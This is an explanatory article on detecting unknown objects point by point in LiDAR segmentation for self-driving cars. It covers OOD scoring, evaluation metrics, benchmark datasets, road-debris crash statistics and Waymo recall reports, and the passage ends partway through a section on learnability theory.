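# Detecting unknown objects point by point in LiDAR segmentation for autonomous driving

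## What does it mean for a LiDAR point to be out of distribution?

LiDAR (light detection and ranging) is a sensor that measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. Many self-driving cars carry one on the roof, where it records the surrounding street as a cloud of points ten or twenty times a second. In semantic segmentation, a neural network gives each point a class label, such as "road", "car" or "person", from a list that engineers fix before training. The list leaves out most of what can end up on a road, such as a sofa, a ladder or a kangaroo. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection adds a second output, a score for each point that should be high if the point belongs to an unknown object, meaning one that fits no class on the list. Papers on driving mostly call this per-point version of OOD detection "anomaly segmentation".

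### What goes into the network and what comes out

A scan is one full sweep of the sensor. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026) represents it as a table with N rows and four columns. Each row is a point $(x_n, y_n, z_n, i_n)$, made up of three coordinates and the intensity of the returning light, which depends on the material, the distance and the angle at which the beam hits the surface. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of real objects on real roads, reports about 100,000 points in a typical scan, with only a few dozen of them on an unknown object.

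A LiDAR scan is an unordered list of points, dense near the car and sparse far away. Unlike a photograph, it has no grid that defines neighbours, so the network's designer has to choose them. Some networks process each raw point with a small block of shared weights, then gather information from the surrounding points with a pooling step that ignores order, such as taking the maximum. Others project the scan onto a flat image, often a range image, in which each row corresponds roughly to one laser beam, each column to a direction around the car, and each pixel value to distance. Ordinary image networks can process this, but a lamp post and the wall twenty metres behind it become neighbours. A third group divides space into small cubes, called voxels, and runs 3D convolutions over the cubes that contain points. Some networks combine these approaches.

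The choice also affects the OOD score. If a network computes one output per pixel or voxel and copies it to the points inside, a flat piece of debris and the asphalt beneath it can get the same score.

Semantic segmentation assigns one class to each point, whatever the input format. SemanticKITTI, a 2019 dataset of labelled scans that much of the field trains on, uses 19 classes, from cars and cyclists to fences, tree trunks and traffic signs. The usual measure of quality is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, IoU is the number of points that both the network and the annotators assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The average over classes is the mean IoU.

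Panoptic segmentation also separates individual objects, so that two parked cars share the label "car" but carry different instance numbers. Its measure, panoptic quality (PQ), first matches predicted objects to real ones wherever their IoU exceeds 50%, and then computes for each class

$$\mathrm{PQ} = \frac{\sum_{\text{matches}} \mathrm{IoU}}{TP + \tfrac{1}{2}FP + \tfrac{1}{2}FN}$$

where TP counts the matches, FP the predicted objects without a real counterpart, and FN the real objects that the network missed.

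### Why a sofa on the road gets a wrong label

For every point the network computes one raw score per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}}$$

and the point receives the label with the highest probability. Take a point on a sofa, and shrink the list to three classes. Logits of 4 for "other vehicle", 2 for "car" and 1 for "road" give probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. Now subtract 10 from each logit. All three are strongly negative, which one might like to read as "none of these", but the probabilities are still 84%, 11% and 4%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The probabilities have to add up to one over the classes on the list. There is no place in the output for doubt about the list itself.

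This is the closed-set assumption, and it leads to errors on real scans. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a closed-set network labeling an armchair in the street as "road". In a scan from Nekrasov and colleagues, a network labels a chair "other vehicle" with high certainty.

### One image, one score, one threshold

OOD detection for deep networks started with whole inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, asked whether a classifier's own softmax output could reveal that an image came from somewhere other than the training distribution. (*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the name of the task.) Their score is the maximum softmax probability, or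 MSP. Turned round so that higher means less familiar, it reads

$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = 1 - \max_{c} p_c(x)$$

The user picks a threshold γ and rejects the image if its score is above γ. That is the whole method.

The score worked surprisingly well. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then gave it pictures of scenes from an unrelated dataset. If one draws a random image from each set, the unfamiliar one gets the higher OOD score about 95% of the time. The top probability is not a reliable measure of confidence, though. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. The noise still got a higher OOD score than a real digit in 90% of pairs, because real digits mostly got probabilities even closer to one. An OOD score can therefore be badly wrong as a probability and still be useful,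 as long as it puts inputs in the right order.

### One score for every point

In the same 2016 paper, Hendrycks and Gimpel also scored parts of an input separately. A part-of-speech tagger labels each word of a text, so they gave each word its own score. With a tagger trained on newspaper text, words from tweets scored higher than newspaper words in 80% of pairs. For words from weblogs, which are closer to newspaper style, the figure was only 61%.

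For LiDAR, Li and colleagues state the task as follows. A scan is a set of points $X = \{x_j\}_{j=1}^{M}$, a network $f_\Theta$ processes it, and a detector G decides for each point

$$G(x_j) = \begin{cases} \text{known}, & S(f_\Theta, x_j) \le \gamma \\ \text{unknown}, & S(f_\Theta, x_j) > \gamma \end{cases}$$

The detector now makes about 100,000 decisions per scan with a single threshold. The network computes the score of $x_j$ from the point's own four values and from its surroundings, so a sofa and the road under it affect each other's scores.

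Meanwhile the car still needs to know where the road and the pedestrians are. Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026), in *DriveOSS*, a dataset recorded in sun, rain, snow and darkness, give separate names to tasks that are easy to run together. In closed-set segmentation each point gets one of the K known classes. Anomaly segmentation yields only the score $s_j$. Open-set segmentation combines the two:

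$$\hat{y}_j = \begin{cases} K+1 \ (\text{unknown}), & s_j > \gamma \\ \hat{y}_j^{\,\text{closed-set}}, & s_j \le \gamma \end{cases}$$

The combination can lower accuracy on the known classes, since a known point that the detector flags by mistake loses a label that may have been correct. Yan and colleagues chose the threshold γ to catch 95% of the unknown points in a separate set of scans, then kept it fixed for the test. LIDO, Mosco and colleagues' network, performed best in the comparison, but its mean IoU over the known classes on the test scans fell from 41.0% before thresholding to 23.0% after. A high detection rate therefore means little unless we also know how many known points were flagged.

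### A new kind of object or a new kind of street

In autonomous driving, a LiDAR point is usually called out of distribution when it belongs to a category missing from the training data, such as a bicycle when the system has no bicycle class. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) calls this semantic shift and treats it as independent of covariate shift, in which the categories stay the same but something else changes, as when a system trained by day has to work at night. For a LiDAR network, covariate shift means a change of sensor, place or weather, which researchers call domain shift. Anomaly segmentation addresses only semantic shift.

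An object can belong to a known class and still look unlike most of the training data. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, mention a vehicle with a large bull bar or a trailer of a kind that is rare in the training set. It is not an unknown object, but a detector could reasonably give it a high out-of-distribution score.

Domain shift alone can substantially lower segmentation quality. Nekrasov and colleagues trained the segmentation network Mask4Former-3D on SemanticKITTI alone, then tested it on SemanticKITTI and on a recording of their own that contained no unknown objects. The 19 classes were identical, but the new recording came from different streets and a sensor with 128 laser beams instead of 64. PQ fell from 61.9 on SemanticKITTI to 42.8 on the new recording, then rose to 52.7 when they added training scans from the newer sensor.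 More labelled scans are a natural remedy for domain shift, but labelling more examples of existing classes, such as cars, does not add a missing class such as "sofa".

A score can respond to both semantic and covariate shift. In experiments on images, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that the leading detectors of the time relied heavily on covariate shift, and so easily flagged pictures of known classes when only the look of the pictures had changed. Real LiDAR tests also mix the two shifts. All six networks in DriveOSS scored lower on known classes in the test scans with unknown objects than in ordinary validation scans, by 3.9 to 20.1 points of mean IoU, even though the calculation excluded the unknown objects. The test scans came from other places, which was enough to make familiar things harder to recognise. A false alarm on such scans might come from a confusing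 object or from a normal hedge in an unfamiliar setting.

### Void points

SemanticKITTI's creators merged some of its 34 raw labels and set others aside to arrive at 19 known classes. Training points without a known-class label are called void points. They stay in the input scan, but training ignores the network's predictions for them.

Void points belong to none of the listed classes, but they are poor examples of unknown objects for two reasons. First, they lack variety. The *Neural Distribution Prior* paper by Li and colleagues reports that a few repetitive structures, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, dominate them. A detector that learns to flag those has learned to find street furniture. Second, the network already processed thousands of void objects during training, though without labels, whereas a wardrobe that fell off a truck would be new to it.

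Objects that were present but ignored in training also complicate testing. Nekrasov and colleagues noticed that current methods react strongly to such objects, which makes it unclear whether a high score on a parking meter, for example, is a success or a false alarm. To avoid counting it as either, annotators mark these objects "unlabeled", and the evaluation skips them and uses only points labeled "inlier" or "outlier".

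Yan and colleagues define outliers partly by location. In DriveOSS, anything outside the 19 classes that stands on the drivable surface or right beside it is an outlier. A permanent fixture off the road, such as a bench or a bin on the far sidewalk, goes into an ignored category. The same model of bin can be an unknown object in one scan and ignored in another. This seems reasonable for a safety benchmark, because a bin in the lane is a hazard, unlike one by a bus stop. But it means that whether an object is unknown depends on the class list, the contents of the training scans and, in DriveOSS, the object's location, as well as its shape.

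### Grading a detector on ten points

Nearly every paper on the subject uses the same three measures. We can compute all three on an invented scan of ten points. Three of the points lie on a sofa, and the detector has given each point a score.

| Where the point lies | OOD score | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| Sofa, backrest | 0.80 | unknown |
| Distant pole | 0.75 | known |
| Sofa, armrest | 0.65 | unknown |
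| Edge of a hedge | 0.60 | known |
| Cyclist | 0.45 | known |
| Sofa, seat | 0.40 | unknown |
| Parked car | 0.30 | known |
| Sidewalk | 0.15 | known |
| Building | 0.10 | known |
| Road | 0.05 | known |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of unknown points caught against the share of known points flagged as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret it more conveniently as the chance that a random unknown point scores higher than a random known one. Three unknown and seven known points make 21 pairs. The backrest outscores all seven known points, the armrest outscores all but the pole, and the seat outscores all but the pole, the hedge and the cyclist. The unknown point therefore scores higher in 17 of the 21 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 81%. Guessing would give 50%.

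FPR95 is the share of known points that the detector flags when the threshold γ is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown points. A lower FPR95 is better. With only three unknown points, catching 95% means catching all of them, so γ must be just below 0.40. The detector then also flags the pole, the hedge and the cyclist, which are three of the seven known points, so the FPR95 is 43%. In open-set segmentation, the cyclist would lose the label "cyclist" as a result.

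Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Recall is the share of unknown points the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged points that are unknown. AP can be computed by going down the table and averaging the precision at each unknown point. The precision is 1 of 1 at the backrest, 2 of 3 at the armrest and 3 of 6 at the seat, and the average of 1, 0.67 and 0.5 is 72%. A detector that guesses at random would get an AP roughly equal to the share of unknown points, which is 30% in the toy scan and a few hundredths of a percent in a typical real one.

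The measures can disagree widely. Suppose the seat of the sofa had scored 0.02 instead of 0.40, perhaps because it is low and flat like road. AP would fall only from 72% to 66%, since the top of the table is unchanged. AUROC would drop to 62%. FPR95 would rise to 100%, because detecting the seat would require flagging every point in the scan.

Something similar happens with real detectors. In DriveOSS, Mask4Former-3D combined with a score called RbA ("rejected by all") has the highest AP, 12.6%, but its FPR95 is 100%. This means it can detect 95% of unknown points only by also flagging every known point as unknown. LIDO has an FPR95 of 32.7%, but someone choosing by AP alone would reject it because its AP is only 4.4%.

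## Why do driving systems meet objects they were not trained on, and does the label matter?

Adding classes to the list would reduce the number of unknown objects a car meets, but not to zero. Some objects, such as pieces of truck tyre, fall onto roads often, but a great many others turn up very rarely, and the list would need an entry for each.

A rough formula, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, estimates how much a log of past objects leaves out. Suppose a fleet of cars has logged $n$ objects lying in the road, and $n_1$ of the kinds in the log occur exactly once. The chance that the next object is of a kind not yet in the log is then about

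$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

If a log of 1,000 objects contains 80 kinds that occur once, the next object has about an 8% chance of being a kind not yet in the log. Logging more objects lowers that chance only slowly, because by the time most of the 80 kinds have turned up again, other kinds have appeared for the first time. A kind that has been logged once also gives a network only one example to learn from.

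New kinds of objects also appear after a dataset is recorded. SemanticKITTI's scans come from drives around Karlsruhe in 2011, several years before companies began leaving rental electric scooters on sidewalks.

Nekrasov and colleagues explain that a separate label for each distinct object is impractical, so dataset makers often put the remaining objects into a category like "other object", which benchmarks then leave out. Real examples of unknown objects accumulate slowly. For STU, Nekrasov and colleagues recorded several hours of ordinary driving, yet only two of their 70 sequences with unknown objects come from public traffic. For the other 68, they placed objects such as a computer monitor on a quiet road themselves, with spotters at both ends to watch for cars.

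### What debris does on real roads

*The Prevalence of Motor Vehicle Crashes Involving Road Debris, United States, 2011-2014* (Tefft, 2016) estimated that debris played a part in 50,658 police-reported crashes a year, with 9,805 injuries and 125 deaths. The STU paper's figure of "more than 50,000 crashes" comes from this estimate. It includes crashes in which something fell from one vehicle and hit another, a vehicle hit a loose object in its lane, or a driver crashed after trying to avoid such an object. It excludes live animals, trees that fell onto a vehicle, wreckage from a crash that had just happened, work zones and everything outside the travel lanes.

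The national databases do not record whether an object was debris, so Tefft read the descriptions of 132 possible cases, confirmed 92, and used the confirmed shares to scale down the national totals. The 95% confidence interval for the number of crashes is about 42,000 to 59,000.

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Safety Impact of Road Debris* (2025) updates the estimate for 2018 to 2023, using 901 police reports from Michigan. It estimates about 53,000 debris-related crashes, 5,467 injuries and 72 deaths a year. The larger sample showed that debris was less often to blame in severe crashes than in minor ones with similar features, which Tefft's sample had been too small to show. The researchers advise against comparing the two studies, and the lower death toll does not mean that roads became safer.

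In the Michigan reports, vehicle parts, mostly tyres, account for 29% of the debris crashes, and fallen cargo such as mattresses, kayaks and barbecue grills accounts for 19%. In another 21%, the police wrote something like "unknown object", so these reports cannot provide a complete class list.

All these figures concern ordinary traffic with human drivers, so they don't measure how often automated cars fail. "Debris" is also not the same as "unknown object". A live moose, for example, is not debris, but none of SemanticKITTI's 19 classes covers it.

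### Hazards when nothing is broken

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that can arise even though every component works as designed. The LiDAR measures correctly, the computer runs the network correctly, and the network still labels an armchair "road". (A different standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in the electronics, such as a failed processor.)

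The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers can write down the known hazardous scenarios, change the design and test again. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for instance with long test drives and randomised simulations, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low. They also have to keep monitoring the system after release. The standard does not require developers to find every hazardous scenario or to use an OOD detector.

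A known scenario can involve an unknown object. People who work on road safety know that ladders fall off vans, so a ladder in the lane is a known hazardous scenario, but it is an unknown object for a network whose 19 classes don't include ladders.

### What the regulator's files contain

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, must report defects and certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Its filings describe collisions with unusual objects, though rarely in enough detail to tell whether the object was unknown to the software.

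Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers the best-known case, 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which caused an injury. The recall applied to 1,212 vehicles and consisted of a software update that they had already received. Waymo attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the way the system responded, without saying which applied in each case. Waymo does not state that the software lacked a category for gates or chains, so the case fits the subject of unknown objects only partly. It does show that a commercial system with several kinds of sensor can drive into a stationary barrier.

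Individual crash reports from 2026 involve objects that are more obviously out of place. In Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) from Austin, a car ran over a flat wooden object with both right wheels at 20 mph in the middle of the night and had to be towed. The car may not have detected the object, or it may have detected it and treated it as safe to drive over. In Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) from Mesa, a trash can bounced off another vehicle and rolled across the road while the Waymo car was travelling at 65 mph. The car had so little time to react that even a perfect detector might not have helped.

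In the Phoenix collision described in Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the car had begun to steer left around some debris when its front right side hit it, so the collision probably did not come from a failure to detect the debris. NHTSA cautions in its guide to these data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, that such reports may be incomplete or unverified. The reports show that driverless cars hit stray objects, but not how many of these collisions a better OOD score would have prevented.

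### Could the car avoid whatever is there?

A LiDAR measures the distance to a sofa in the same way as the distance to a car, so perhaps the vehicle does not need a label at all. It could stop or go round anything solid in its lane. If this works, OOD detection is unnecessary because the LiDAR measurements are already enough to avoid the object.

The traditional way to build such a system is to remove the ground from the scan and group the points that remain:

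1. Estimate the ground. A common algorithm called RANSAC (random sample consensus) picks three points at random, lays a plane through them, and counts how many points in the scan are within a tolerance τ of the plane, say 20 cm. It repeats this many times and keeps the plane with the most points, which on a street is normally the road.
2. Delete all points within τ of that plane.
3. Link any two remaining points that are less than a distance ε apart, say half a metre. Each connected group counts as one object, and the program discards groups of only a few points as noise.
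4. Draw a box around each group and follow the boxes from scan to scan to estimate their speed. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path, then keeps clear of the boxes.

None of these steps uses a class list. Step 2 removes the lowest 20 cm of a sofa 80 cm high, and the rest becomes a box.

Occupancy prediction does without separate objects and estimates which parts of the surrounding space are full. In its older form, a program divides the space into voxels and follows each laser pulse. A pulse that comes back from 30 m away indicates that the voxels along its path are empty and the one at its end is full. It gives no information about the voxels behind. Since any single measurement may be wrong, the program adds up the evidence for each voxel as log-odds:

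$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the voxel is full given only the latest measurement, and the sum starts at zero, which corresponds to a probability of 50%. If two measurements each give 70%, the combined probability is 84%. A third such measurement raises it to 93%.

Newer systems train a neural network to predict which voxels are full from a few scans or camera images, including voxels that no pulse has reached. To get the correct answers for training, engineers correct many scans from the same drive for the car's movement, overlay them, and mark every voxel that contains points as full. Moving objects smear in the overlay and need separate treatment. In the class-agnostic version, nobody has to name what fills a voxel, and the network outputs only the probability that it is full.

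Detecting obstacles by their shape, without relying on labels, has several advantages. An armchair that a segmentation network labels "road" still rises well above the ground plane, so it still shows up as a box or a set of occupied voxels. Ground removal and clustering needs no training examples of armchairs. Human drivers, too, may brake for a dark shape on the motorway without identifying it. If the system is too cautious, the usual result is a needless stop, which is better than a collision.

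One of Waymo's recalls seems to support the argument. In May 2024, a car that was pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), this kind of collision could happen only if four conditions all held: the pole stood within the road and the map showed no hard edge around it, the perception system gave it a low "damage score", it was in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car keep away. So the software had detected the pole but misjudged it. A simple rule to stay clear of anything solid would probably have prevented the crash.

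### Planks and chains

Ground removal can delete low objects along with the road. With τ at 20 cm, step 2 removes a plank 4 cm thick. Lowering τ to 3 cm would keep the plank, but real roads are not flat. If the road begins to rise by one degree 20 m ahead of the car, its surface at 40 m is 35 cm above the plane, and the program treats asphalt as an obstacle. Engineers can fit a separate plane to each small patch of road, but a plane may then fit the top of something low and wide, such as a mattress, and the program counts the mattress as ground.

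Nekrasov and colleagues write that ground removal is often sensitive to its settings, gives noisy results and misses many smaller objects. They make this claim in one sentence of their review of earlier work and give no figures, so it is expert opinion more than measurement. The claim agrees with the geometry, and it matters for STU, whose objects are typically less than a metre high.

Step 3 can discard thin objects. Only a few pulses hit a chain across a driveway, and if the resulting group is below the minimum size, the program throws it away. We can't tell from Waymo's recall report whether something like this happened in the collisions with chains.

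Occupancy prediction does not depend on a single ground plane, but its voxel size sets a similar limit, since a thin plank shares its voxel with the road beneath it. Halving the side length of the voxels multiplies their number by eight. In principle, a trained network may also do worse on shapes it has seldom seen, even if it does not use classes. The space just above the road is almost always empty in its training data, and a rare small object fills only a handful of voxels, so the network is penalized very little for predicting "empty" there.

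### Bags, bricks and traffic cones

Suppose the geometry were perfect. A crumpled plastic bag and a brick can fill boxes of similar size, and the car should treat them very differently. At 65 mph (29 m/s), with hard braking at 7 m/s², it needs

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{29^2}{2 \times 7} \approx 60 \text{ m}$$

to stop, even if it reacts instantly. Braking like that for a bag invites the driver behind to crash into the car.

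The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety study includes figures on what happens when drivers try to avoid objects. The last column is calculated from its totals for 2018 to 2023.

| What happened | Crashes per year | Deaths per year | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object fell from or was set in motion by another vehicle | 23,284 | 17 | 0.7 |
| Vehicle hit an object lying in the road | 24,239 | 20 | 0.8 |
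| Vehicle crashed after avoiding an object | 5,764 | 35 | 6.1 |

Crashes after an avoidance manoeuvre, usually a swerve, account for 11% of the total but nearly half of the deaths. A needless manoeuvre can therefore have worse consequences than a short delay. These figures don't prove that drivers should hit objects rather than avoid them, because the table leaves out successful swerves. An automated car that monitors the lanes beside it may also choose better than a startled person.

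Waymo's damage score suggests that the company has reached a similar view, since a planner that treated all solid objects alike would not need one. But a system that ranks objects by the damage they could do can rank one wrongly, as the utility pole illustrates. Poles are among SemanticKITTI's 19 classes, so this error can happen even with a familiar kind of object.

The planner also has to predict where things will go. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that was being towed backwards at an angle, sticking out into the next lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion. The case can support either side of the argument over whether labels matter. A planner that accounted for towing would have predicted that the pickup would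 follow the truck. But a simple tracker that extended the pickup's measured motion, with no assumptions about how pickups drive, might also have predicted its path correctly.

Traffic cones are a harder case for the geometric approach. On May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The gap between the cones was wide enough for a car, so it was free space in terms of occupancy, and only the meaning of the cones showed that the lane was closed.

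Flooding poses a similar problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a car that detected possibly impassable water on a 40 mph road, slowed down, but still drove into it. A system that detects only raised obstacles would miss standing water because it has no height above the road.

These are good arguments for knowing what things are, but weaker ones for OOD detection. Cones, floods and towed pickups are not unknown objects in the sense of a missing class. If neither the bag nor the brick is on the class list, an ideal OOD score would be high for both, so the planner could not use it to determine which one the car can drive over.

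The score has a more modest use, which is to flag labels the planner should not rely on. If a group of points has the label "car" and a low OOD score, the planner can predict that it will move like a car. If the score is high, the planner should use only the measured position and speed, and leave more room. The score may also help with the plank that ground removal deletes, because a segmentation network still has the plank's points and their intensities. The network would have to distinguish a few points on wood from thousands on the surrounding asphalt.

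## Why is scoring every point harder than scoring a whole image?

A point-wise detector commonly has to pick out a few points on a plank among thousands on asphalt. Camera images present a similar problem, because an unknown object usually fills a tiny part of the picture and has familiar things around it. Most of the reasons scoring points is harder than scoring whole images therefore apply to both LiDAR and cameras.

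### Fifty points in a hundred thousand

Take a scan of 100,000 points, 50 of which lie on an unknown object. The detector that Li and colleagues built around their neural distribution prior has an FPR95 of 3.3% on STU's test scans, while the best earlier method in their comparison has 58%. At an FPR95 of 3.3%, a detector flags 47.5 of the 50 unknown points on average, along with about 3,300 of the 99,950 known ones. Its precision is

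$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

where π is the share of unknown points in the data, r is the recall and f is the share of known points that the detector flags. In this scan the precision is 1.4%, or about 69 false alarms for every correct one. With the same r and f on an equal mix of known and unknown images, it would be 97%.

The value of f would have to be below about 0.05%, some 70 times lower than 3.3%, for half of the flagged points to be unknown. At that level, the result depends on the strangest few dozen known points in each scan, some of which may be annotation mistakes. If annotators overlooked a box on the road and marked its 50 points as known, a perfect detector would flag the box as well as the labelled object, and its measured precision would be 50%.

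AUROC doesn't reflect any of this. Li and colleagues' detector has an AUROC of 99.3% on the same test scans, which means that on average 0.7% of the known points score higher than a random unknown point. In a scan of 100,000 points, that is about 740 points. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed within the known points and within the unknown points, so the share of unknown data doesn't affect it. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned in 2016 that AUROC is not ideal when one group is far larger than the other.

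The detector's AP of 61% is compatible with a precision of 1.4% because AP averages precision over all levels of recall, while the 1.4% is for one demanding setting in an invented scan. The detector must be fairly precise for the unknown points that stand out most, and it loses precision as the threshold drops low enough to catch the rest. A developer who accepted a lower recall would get far fewer false alarms.

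### Would an image detector do any better?

Image benchmarks contain many unknown images because their designers put them there. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output* (2019) uses an error measure that assumes known and unknown inputs are equally likely. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) uses one unknown example for every five known ones in all its experiments. Unknown images may be much rarer in actual use. If one in every 2,000 images given to a hospital's classifier were unknown, its precision at the same r and f would also be 1.4%. The drop from 97% to 1.4% comes entirely from the smaller share of unknowns in the data, so it is not a fair measure of how much harder points are than images.

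However, some of the rarity is inherent in scoring points. The share of unknown points in a long drive is the share of scans that contain an unknown object, multiplied by the share of points on the object within those scans. Only the first factor applies when a detector scores whole images. Suppose one scan in 1,000 contains an unknown object, and the object again has 50 of 100,000 points. With r at 95% and f at 3.3%, precision would be 2.8% for a detector that scores whole scans and about 0.0014% for one that scores points. STU leaves out most of the first factor because every test sequence contains at least one unknown object.

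The table applies the same r and f to different shares of unknown data. Two of the shares come from camera datasets. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) reports that unknown objects fill, on average, 0.83% of an image in BDD-Anomaly and 0.11% in Lost and Found.

| Share of unknown data | Precision at r = 95%, f = 3.3% | Highest f for 50% precision |
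|---|---|---|
| 50% (equal mix of images) | 97% | 95% |
| 17% (one unknown image to five known) | 85% | 19% |
| 0.83% (BDD-Anomaly pixels) | 19% | 0.8% |
| 0.11% (Lost and Found pixels) | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.05% (the invented scan) | 1.4% | 0.05% |

Image benchmarks are also easier because, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, most of them treat the entire image as unknown, for example a close-up of a texture shown to a network trained to recognize objects. Giving one score to a street scene with a small sofa in it would be much harder, because nearly everything in the picture would be familiar.

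### The same score on images and on pixels

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested the same OOD scores on whole images and on pixels. One of them, MaxLogit, is the negative of the largest logit. For whole images, they used a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 object categories and showed it noise, textures and scenes. For pixels, they trained a segmentation network on each of two sets of street scenes. For StreetHazards, they inserted 250 3D models, including kangaroos and bathtubs, into simulated streets. BDD-Anomaly consists of real photographs, with motorcycles, bicycles and trains as the unknown objects.

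| Test with MaxLogit | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images, ImageNet (mean of six tests) | 87.2% | 35.8% | 45.8% |
| Pixels, StreetHazards | 89.3% | 26.5% | 10.6% |
| Pixels, BDD-Anomaly | 92.6% | 14.0% | 5.4% |

The pixel tests look easier than the image tests by AUROC and FPR95, but their AP is several times lower. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the low AP to the imbalance between known and unknown pixels. This explanation is consistent with the results on BDD-Anomaly, where a random detector would have an AP of about 0.8%, so an AP of 5.4% is well above chance. The comparison between pixel and image tests isn't controlled, since the networks and the unknown objects also differ. In 2025, Nekrasov and colleagues gave the same explanation for the low point-level scores of their first detectors on STU.

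An image-level method can also need too much computation or memory when applied to every pixel. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) adapted several image-level methods, but only ones that were computationally feasible at the pixel level. An ensemble, which compares the outputs of several networks, is much less practical for segmentation because the images and networks are larger and quickly fill the graphics card's memory.

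### From noticing an object to outlining it

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (2021), a benchmark for camera images, describes the task as finding the image regions that contain classes never seen in training. When a detector scores a whole image, a high score is correct no matter which part of the image caused it, so a strange-looking sofa backrest may be enough. A point-level detector also has to give high scores to the seat, the armrests and the legs. If it flags 10 of the sofa's 50 points, it has detected something unusual, but its recall is only 20%, and the planner may steer around only the flagged part of the sofa.

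On the STU test set, Li and colleagues' detector ranks individual points well but finds only 26% of the unknown objects. To count the objects found, they group the flagged points into objects and match these to the real ones by the same 50% IoU rule as in panoptic quality. One likely reason for the gap is that point-level measures give more weight to objects with many points. A nearby chair with 300 points counts as much as 60 distant objects with five points each.

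Precision is also higher when counting objects instead of points. The published recall and recognition quality (the second factor in PQ, which depends on matched, missed and false objects) imply that the detector reports about 0.4 false objects for each real one in the test set, so around 40% of the objects it reports are real. MaxLogit finds the same 26% of objects, but reports about 23 false ones for each real one. The 1.4% precision for points is therefore a poor guide to how many false objects a planner would see, although the higher precision for objects comes with a much lower recall.

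*Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that scoring camera images pixel by pixel works for isolated anomalies but has trouble covering whole objects. It proposes combining the pixel scores with SAM (Segment Anything Model), which can outline objects without naming them.

### New objects with familiar parts

A wardrobe lying on the road may be unlike anything in the training data, but a small patch of its side is flat and smooth, like the side of a van. The leg of an upturned table resembles a thin pole. A network that judged each point only by its immediate surroundings could not tell these parts from the known objects they resemble, however well it was trained, but a person looking at the whole object easily could. Nekrasov and colleagues observed that networks commonly label large unknown objects as pedestrians or other vehicles,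 which suggests that resemblance to known classes is a problem for whole objects too.

Rarity makes ambiguous parts much harder to deal with. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a patch belongs to an unknown object:

$$\frac{P(\text{unknown} \mid \text{patch})}{P(\text{known} \mid \text{patch})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(\text{patch} \mid \text{unknown})}{P(\text{patch} \mid \text{known})}$$

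Suppose a certain kind of patch is 100 times more common on unknown objects than on known ones. If half the data is unknown, such a patch belongs to an unknown object 99% of the time. If only 50 of 100,000 points are unknown, it belongs to a known object about 95% of the time, and it would have to be about 2,000 times more common on unknown objects for the odds to be even.

### What the learnability theorems prove

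Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied this kind of ambiguity mathematically. They asked when an algorithm trained only on known data is guaranteed to learn to detect unknown data. They call the task learnable if, as the training set grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any model in its family could reach. This must happen at a guaranteed rate for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration. The algorithm is not given α, the share of unknown data in the test, which can take any value from zero up to almost one.

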